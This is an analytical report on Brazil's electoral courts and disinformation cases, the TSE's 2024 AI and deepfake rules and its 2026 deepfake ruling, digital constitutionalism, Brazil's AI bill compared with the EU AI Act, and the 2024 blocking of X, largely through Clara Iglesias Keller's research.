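Keller and Arguelhes discuss a few prominent cases. The best evidence on the ordinary work of the electoral courts is *Adjudicating Fake News*, a 2025 draft that Lancieri, Pereira Neto and colleagues wrote for a workshop at Columbia Law School. They collected 1,492 disinformation cases from the 2018 election and coded 2,186 decisions in them. Judges ordered removal in about half of the decisions, more often against ordinary citizens (54.5%) than against candidates (43.5%). They cited no earlier case in 53% of decisions, and they reversed only 15% of their interim rulings, most of which they had made before hearing the defendant.

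The removal rate is hard to interpret by itself, because candidates presumably sue over the worst posts. Reversals were rare, which is more worrying because it suggests that first impressions usually decided the case. The draft reports that incumbents won 49% of their cases in the average state, against 35% for other politicians, and treats this as preliminary evidence of capture. But nationwide the two groups did equally well, so the gap may come from states with few cases.

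Lancieri and colleagues assess the system by five criteria. The first four, from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, are that it should develop effective standards that protect speech, avoid imposing one country's rules on the world, keep decisions away from an unaccountable private bureaucracy, and prevent states from using private platforms to control society. The fifth is that it should act quickly enough to matter in an election.

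Brazil does well on several of these. Public judges decide, normally within 24 hours, and their orders apply only in Brazil and lapse after the election. That time limit is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, given the TSE's later rulings on the voting system. Brazil does worst on standards. Judges never settled what counts as "known to be untrue", and even in a sample of prominent cases from 2022, 37% of removal orders cited no source beyond the contested material. The verdict on state control is mixed. Lancieri and colleagues trust courts more than an agency that the governing party might abuse, but they think the STF has concentrated too much authority in one judge, with few ways to appeal, and cite the 2024 suspension of the platform X as an example.

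Their data are also relevant to Keller's older objection that courts are selective. Only candidates, parties, coalitions and prosecutors can file these complaints, and Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the rulings made much difference to the total amount of disinformation. The 2022 resolution reduced this selectivity by letting the TSE act on its own initiative, but the court's impartiality is harder to defend when it can start the cases it will decide.

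Christopher Hernandez-Roy and Michael McKenna make a more fundamental criticism in *Brazil’s Misaligned Censorship Policy Risks Cutting Off Free Speech to Spite Disinformation*, a 2023 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They object to any state restriction based on the content or viewpoint of speech, and point to police raids that Moraes ordered on businessmen who had discussed a possible coup in a private WhatsApp group. They argue that censorship drives people to places where their views grow more extreme, and that people who support it may later be censored themselves.

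Keller and Arguelhes share the second worry but disagree about where Moraes's powers came from. The commentary attributes them to Brazil's civil law tradition, in which judges investigate more than they do in the United States. Keller and Arguelhes show that the STF acquired them by stretching one of its own rules, so the expansion is harder to excuse but easier to reverse. The commentary also says little about who else could have restrained a sitting president in 2022.

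### The rules for the 2024 local elections

In February 2024 the TSE adopted Regulation 23,732 for that year's municipal elections, which included Brazil's first rules on AI in campaigns. Congress was discussing an AI bill, but new electoral laws cannot take effect if Congress passes them less than a year before a vote, according to The Brazilian Report's *Experts want to limit AI in 2024 municipal elections* (2024). The TSE could act later because its resolutions formally only apply existing law.

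Kira, Keller and colleagues (2025) examine this regulation in *Current Challenges in Digital Elections*, a legal case study. They trace the TSE's rules since 2017, analyse the new ones, and use court decisions, reports by monitoring groups and an enquiry to the TSE to follow how the new rules have been applied. Seven of the eight authors, including Keller, sat on the expert committee that advised the court on digital election integrity, alongside Moraes and his successor as TSE president, Cármen Lúcia. They disclose this role, which gave them knowledge that outsiders lack but also means they are partly assessing rules they helped to shape.

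The table classifies the main rules by Keller's targets of 2021, which the paper itself does not use.

| Subject | Rule | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Microtargeting | Campaigns and platforms must disclose the personal data they use to profile voters. Profiling at least 10% of the electorate with sensitive data or new technology may require an impact assessment | Data |
| Political advertising | Platforms must keep a public, searchable library showing who paid, how much, and whom each advertisement reached | Structure |
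| AI-generated content | Campaigns must label it. Deepfakes, and chatbots that impersonate people, are forbidden; a candidate can lose the candidacy or the office | Content |
| Platform duties | Platforms must assess their effect on elections and limit the spread of false content. They may not sell promotion for it, and courts can make them distribute corrections free of charge | Structure and content |
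| Liability | Platforms are liable if they do not immediately remove certain content, such as hate speech, disinformation or unlabelled AI material, even without a court order | Content |

The first two rules are close to what Keller recommended to parliaments in 2021. In Brazil, however, a court made them, and this caused a problem with the rule on liability. That rule contradicted the Marco Civil, which at the time still required a court order for liability. Kira and colleagues report that many specialists thought the TSE had exceeded its powers, because it may implement federal statutes but not override them. They suggest keeping the 2024 rules for 2026 but leave this one out.

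The courts hardly used the most ambitious provisions, the articles on platform duties and liability. The TSE told the researchers in May 2025 that it had found no precedents applying them. Meta and Google took some steps under agreements with the court, such as displaying official election information, but false information and deepfakes still spread.

Courts applied the AI rules more often, but inconsistently. One regional court might treat any digitally altered image as a deepfake, while another acted only against realistic fakes likely to deceive. Judges also tended to order removal when a post had gone viral, although the regulation set no threshold for that. A broad definition can cover harmless posts. The mayor of Salvador, Bruno Reis, posted an obviously manipulated video of himself dancing, which Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) counts as a violation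 of the deepfake ban. The same report found that harmful deepfakes had limited reach and impact. Some were still serious for their victims, including fake sexual images of women candidates. The limited reach of deepfakes is weak evidence that the ban worked, because nobody knows how many would have circulated without it.

Kira and colleagues recommend that the TSE define "deepfake" and "virality", continue its public hearings, and publish an evaluation of how the rules worked. They ask Congress to pass the AI bill PL 2338/2023, a competition law for digital markets, and a platform law with a supervisory body. They also say platforms should do more than the legal minimum and measure whether their precautions reduce risk.

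They also want rules on transparency, data protection and the authenticity of content to apply before the official campaign, because influencers build their audiences long before it starts. This recommendation fits least well with the 2024 article, which warned against letting electoral standards spread into ordinary life. The conflict is small for transparency and data protection rules, which do not forbid anyone to speak, but it would be larger for a permanent deepfake ban.

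In *Electoral Oversight and the Realities of Digital Campaigning* (2026), a Weizenbaum Institute interview about the paper, Keller describes the rules as "regulatory experimentation" rather than a finished model. She defends the TSE's role as part of its constitutional mandate, but says its rules cannot provide the accountability democracies should demand of large platforms, because the rules cover only electoral propaganda during the electoral period. The advertising libraries are a partial exception because, according to the paper, platforms must maintain them all year.

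### The deepfake ruling of 2026

Keller expected the rules to change again before the presidential election of October 2026. On 1 September, the TSE supplied one of the definitions that she and her co-authors had asked for. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), the court decided that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording and serves to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statements of a living, dead or fictitious person. The court also voted five to two to limit the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda.

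The case concerned an AI-generated video of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for president, shown at the convention that nominated Flávio. Parties allied with Lula asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, and the court refused by four votes to three. It added that broadcasting a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning.

The definition resolves the main inconsistency of 2024 in favour of the narrower reading, and a parody like the dancing mayor's would now probably be lawful. But the definition came late. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 pending cases, including some about simulated endorsements and invented polls, could depend on the ruling. Kira and colleagues had recommended public hearings, but the judges had planned to discuss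 their criteria in a closed meeting, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026).

Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* cites a count of 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020 and a 356% rise in 2026. Because the count covers decisions, the rise may reflect a greater readiness to sue as well as more deepfakes.

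The ruling is also an early test of the warning about who would lead the TSE. In August the TSE (2026) named Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed to the STF, as its president. He wrote the leading opinion in the video case, and André Mendonça, another Bolsonaro appointee, voted with him. The result favoured Bolsonaro's party, but it is weak evidence of capture because the two needed two more votes, and one came from Dias Toffoli, whom Lula had appointed.

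## AI regulation, power and digital sovereignty, 2022 to 2026

Like courts, platforms make rules in place of parliaments. They write rules for billions of users, enforce them and judge the appeals. Some legal scholars call this private rule-making, along with laws and charters on digital rights, "digital constitutionalism". In *Digital Constitutionalism*, Pereira and Keller (2022) argue that the term is too vague to explain much and can make private power look more legitimate than it is. Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira is the constitutional lawyer whose work on health care lawsuits Keller had used in 2020.

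### What constitutional language can hide

Pereira and Keller start from the eighteenth-century liberal revolutions, which produced the modern constitution as a legal instrument for limiting state power and protecting individuals. In the twentieth century, autocratic governments also adopted written constitutions, but without accepting the limits. Karl Loewenstein described how these texts served to disguise rule by force. The word "constitution" suggested that a government restrained itself, whether or not it did, and Pereira and Keller fear that platforms may now benefit from the word in the same way.

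They find scholars using "digital constitutionalism" for three different things:

- charters and declarations of rights for the internet, whoever wrote them;
- the extension of existing constitutional rights to threats from new technology;
- any means of enforcing constitutional values online, from European regulations to bodies that companies set up for themselves.

They do not object to extending rights, since constitutions have taken in social and environmental concerns before. One of their examples comes from a case about the transfer of data to Brazil's intelligence agency, in which Justice Gilmar Mendes wrote in 2020 that the protection of personal data was a constitutional right in itself. An amendment added that right to the constitution two years later. Another example is the Italian scholar Oreste Pollicino's call for new rights in response to AI, such as a right to an explanation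 of automated decisions.

The charters trouble them more. These include the Marco Civil, often called Brazil's "Internet Constitution", along with corporate statements and even terms of service. Many of these texts do not bind the companies whose power they are supposed to limit.

They mainly criticize using the term for means of enforcement. In 2019 Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on users' posts, and commentators soon called it "Facebook's Supreme Court". The board manages its own affairs, but Meta's trust fund pays for it and it judges posts by Meta's Community Standards. Other scholars apply the constitutional label to the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Luciano Floridi also applies it to the EU AI Act. The term therefore covers both a law that limits a company and a body the company founded.

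According to Pereira and Keller, this obscures who authorised the rules. They cite the German jurist Dieter Grimm, who holds that a constitution expresses a political decision by the people, establishes and regulates public power, and takes precedence over all other law. A platform's rules do not come from such a decision. Suppose two platforms offer users the same appeal procedure, one because a statute requires it and the other by choice. Users may notice no difference until the second company abolishes its procedure. Pereira and Keller also cite a 2021 argument by Keller and Blayne Haggart that debates on platform governance tend to neglect how much democratic legitimacy state regulation adds.

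They also criticize some state regulation, citing Natali Helberger's warning that a law making platforms responsible for public values may confirm them as the rulers of online speech. Transparency and due process duties carry this risk, as Keller had conceded when she recommended them a year earlier. But the 2022 article gives no test for distinguishing duties that limit a company's power from duties that entrench it, so the warning could apply to almost any regulation that leaves the large platforms in place.

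The claim about language is also untested. Pereira and Keller show that journalists and scholars use constitutional metaphors, but offer no evidence that these lead legislators or users to accept more private power. Constitutional language can also be used to criticize platforms. Nicolas Suzor, whom Pereira and Keller discuss, measures platforms against the rule of law and finds that they perform very poorly.

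Keller and Pereira (2025), in *Digital constitutionalism as an online speech governance framework*, apply their critique to recent initiatives on online speech. In the same volume, Edoardo Celeste answers the concept's critics with a "counter-critique" in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*. He had earlier defined digital constitutionalism as an ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to a digital society. Keller and Pereira largely exempt that usage from their objections, so the two sides seem closer than the titles suggest. Keller also edited *Constitutionalising Social Media* with Celeste and Amélie Heldt, and the Weizenbaum Institute lists her as a member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network.

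### AI and political participation

Keller's recent research also covers what the spread of AI means for political participation. She spoke on this with Ricardo Poppi and Andreas Jungherr in a webinar organised by a University of Münster project on online participation in cities. In *Artificial Intelligence for Participation*, a policy brief for public managers, Campagnucci, Vaz and colleagues (2025) thank the three speakers and say the brief reflects their contributions.

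The brief attributes one argument to "Hoffman and Keller", presumably Jeanette Hofmann and Clara Iglesias Keller. In this argument, democracy presupposes conflicting views, so questions about how people should behave or how society should work have no mathematical solution, which is the kind of solution AI can be expected to supply. The greatest challenge for a democracy, in this argument, is to discuss its common problems and goals and agree on how to describe them.

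For example, once a city has decided that it wants the shortest average bus journey, software can find the routes that achieve this. But software cannot settle whether shorter journeys matter more than serving a remote, poor district, because traffic data cannot resolve residents' disagreement about that.

The brief's conclusions belong to Campagnucci and colleagues, not to Keller. They focus on using AI to help citizens take part in policy, which they distinguish from citizens taking part in decisions about AI. One of their examples is Pol.is, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements or add their own, and an algorithm groups the opinions. Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss regulating Uber, and it initially inspired a Brazilian tool, Empurrando Juntas. They treat such tools as possible aids to debate, but also mention qualitative analyses suggesting that voting on statements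 can entrench positions and reduce plurality.

The argument attributed to Keller is decisive against letting a model choose a city's goals, but weaker against software that only sorts opinions, because people still make the decision. The software's designers still decide which opinions count as similar and which statements people see first. Keller had already described this kind of influence in platforms' ranking systems, and it would be no less political in a city's consultation.

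### Brazil's AI bill and the EU AI Act

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill the following year. Its stated aims were to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems, for the benefit of people, democracy and scientific development (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). The European Union adopted its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2024.

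Keller's only published comment on the bill seems to be her 2025 recommendation, made with Kira and colleagues, that Congress should pass it. The comparison below uses her criteria, but she did not make it herself.

| Subject | EU AI Act | PL 2338/2023, as the Senate approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Forbids some practices; strict duties for high-risk uses; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; separate rules for general-purpose models | Forbids systems of "excessive risk"; strict duties for high-risk uses; separate rules for general-purpose and generative systems |
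| Rights of affected people | Anyone may complain to an authority; people affected by certain high-risk decisions may demand an explanation | Everyone has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination; people affected by high-risk systems may also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review |
| Civil liability | No rules on compensation; national law and the EU's product liability directive apply | Consumer law or the Civil Code applies; a judge may shift the burden of proof in the victim's favour |
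| Supervision | National authorities; the European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | A national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority |
| Public participation | A forum of companies, researchers and civil society advises the authorities | Impact assessments of high-risk systems must have public conclusions, apart from trade secrets |

The two laws are most alike in their risk classes. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the Brazilian classes depend on a system's impact on human life and fundamental rights. Before the vote, senators removed social networks' recommendation systems from the high-risk list. This is a serious omission for anyone who shares Keller's view that platforms exercise power largely through ranking. It leaves the regulation of these systems to whatever rules Congress or the Supreme Court makes for platforms.

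The bill gives affected people more rights, although Europeans also have rights against automated decisions under data protection law. It also covers compensation more fully, but mostly by referring to existing codes. The original 2023 text would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable regardless of fault, but the Senate dropped that rule.

The AI bill's biggest improvement on the Fake News Bill is in supervision, since the earlier bill never settled who would enforce it. A regulator can examine a system before anyone sues, which answers Keller's objection that courts are selective. It can also protect people who do not know that software made a decision about them. How well this works will depend on the staff and money the data protection authority receives.

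The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to private standards organisations. A company that follows their harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties once the Commission has published the references to those standards. Keller's question of who regulates therefore applies to the AI Act too, even though an elected parliament helped to adopt it. The standards have a legal mandate that the Oversight Board lacks, but engineers and company representatives may still settle questions about acceptable risk that parliament left open.

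### Where the two laws stand

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to apply them from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

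Brazil still has no AI law. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and an agreement between the parties. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee to examine it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

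The hearings let people outside Congress speak, which counts in the bill's favour on Keller's requirement of democratic participation, but the number of hearings does not show whether they changed the text. The later steps depended on congressional leaders. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta postponed the vote in June 2026 and made the bill's progress conditional on talks with the Senate. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026).

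By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies had no general AI law but faced strict, immediate demands from the electoral court. As with platforms, a court had made binding rules while Congress was still negotiating. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached.

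In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column of 23 November, Leitão (2026) blames the delay on a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the platforms. Leitão names Nikolas Ferreira, of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, as one of the most active, and says the group's two targets were the AI bill and the bill on competition in digital markets. The Chamber passed the competition bill in early December, so the group can delay bills but has no veto over them. The AI bill may still be harder to pass, because it also deals with copyright and needs an agreement between the two houses.

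### Does Brazil copy Europe?

Critics have described the bill as an import from the EU because it shares risk classes with EU law. Laura Schertel Mendes, who was the rapporteur of the commission of jurists, and Beatriz Kira deny this. Their view fits the bill's provisions on liability and the rights of affected people, which differ from the EU's, but it fits the basic design less well.

Other participants in the debate care more about the design's purpose than its origin. *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), by the Brazilian digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, argues that regulation is essential to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination. It asks for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards, and warns that the law could otherwise endorse racist and colonial perspectives.

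A law could pursue this goal with European instruments. For example, an impact assessment would serve it if companies had to measure a system's errors separately for Black and white Brazilians, but not if they only had to report average accuracy. The coalition's demand is therefore about what companies must do, which is easy to miss in a dispute about where the instruments came from.

Keller has not treated a rule's foreign origin as an objection. In her work on platforms, she recommended looking to Germany's NetzDG while criticising its limits. Under her two requirements for a legitimate rule, participation and efficiency, the AI bill's legitimacy would depend on whether Brazilians had a real part in adopting it and whether Brazil's institutions can make it work, not on whether its rules were copied.

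### Digital sovereignty and the suspension of X

Digital sovereignty can mean a state's ability to apply its own law to digital services or, in a more demanding sense, its control over the technology those services depend on. Brazil's best-known recent conflict over the first kind involved X, formerly Twitter.

In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. Comas-Sanchez recounts in *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Censorship?* that the company had disobeyed orders to appoint a legal representative in the country and to follow directives in investigations into misinformation and online threats. Its dispute with Justice Alexandre de Moraes had been developing for months. The Court also threatened fines of R$50,000 a day for people who used a virtual private network to get around the block. It restored access in October, after X had complied and paid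 its fines.

The Weizenbaum Institute lists technology bans among Keller's recent topics, but her analyses of blocking described earlier concern YouTube, Telegram and websites in general, so applying them to X extends her work. In her thesis, she objected that blocking a whole site usually fails to contain the content at issue. The order against X was instead meant to make the company obey, and it achieved that within six weeks. It was much more efficient than the YouTube block in the Cicarelli case.

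The harm was also much greater. X had 21.5 million users in Brazil, according to *On Digital Sovereignty*, an article in a Yale journal, and nearly all of them lost access because of a dispute they were not part of. The article recommends graduated enforcement instead of blanket bans. This is a sensible default, but a company with no representative and few assets in the country can ignore the milder steps, and the Court did use fines.

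Keller's requirement of democratic participation is harder to meet. The confrontation grew out of powers that the Court had developed largely by itself, starting with the Fake News Inquiry of 2019, which Just Security describes as the Court's first sustained intervention in platform governance. The Court has since required all platforms to have a legal representative in Brazil, a rule that is more predictable than an order against one company but was still written by judges.

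A ban also does little for sovereignty in the more demanding sense. Campagnucci and colleagues note that the high cost of training large language models tends to leave only a few large companies able to produce them. They add that the states where AI companies are based can use sanctions and embargoes on technology, and that global corporations are often more powerful than states outside the centre. The threat to block X worked because the company wanted to keep its Brazilian users and Brazilians had other social networks to use. A government whose hospitals or tax offices ran on a foreign AI model could not threaten to block it so easily, because doing so would also shut down its own services.
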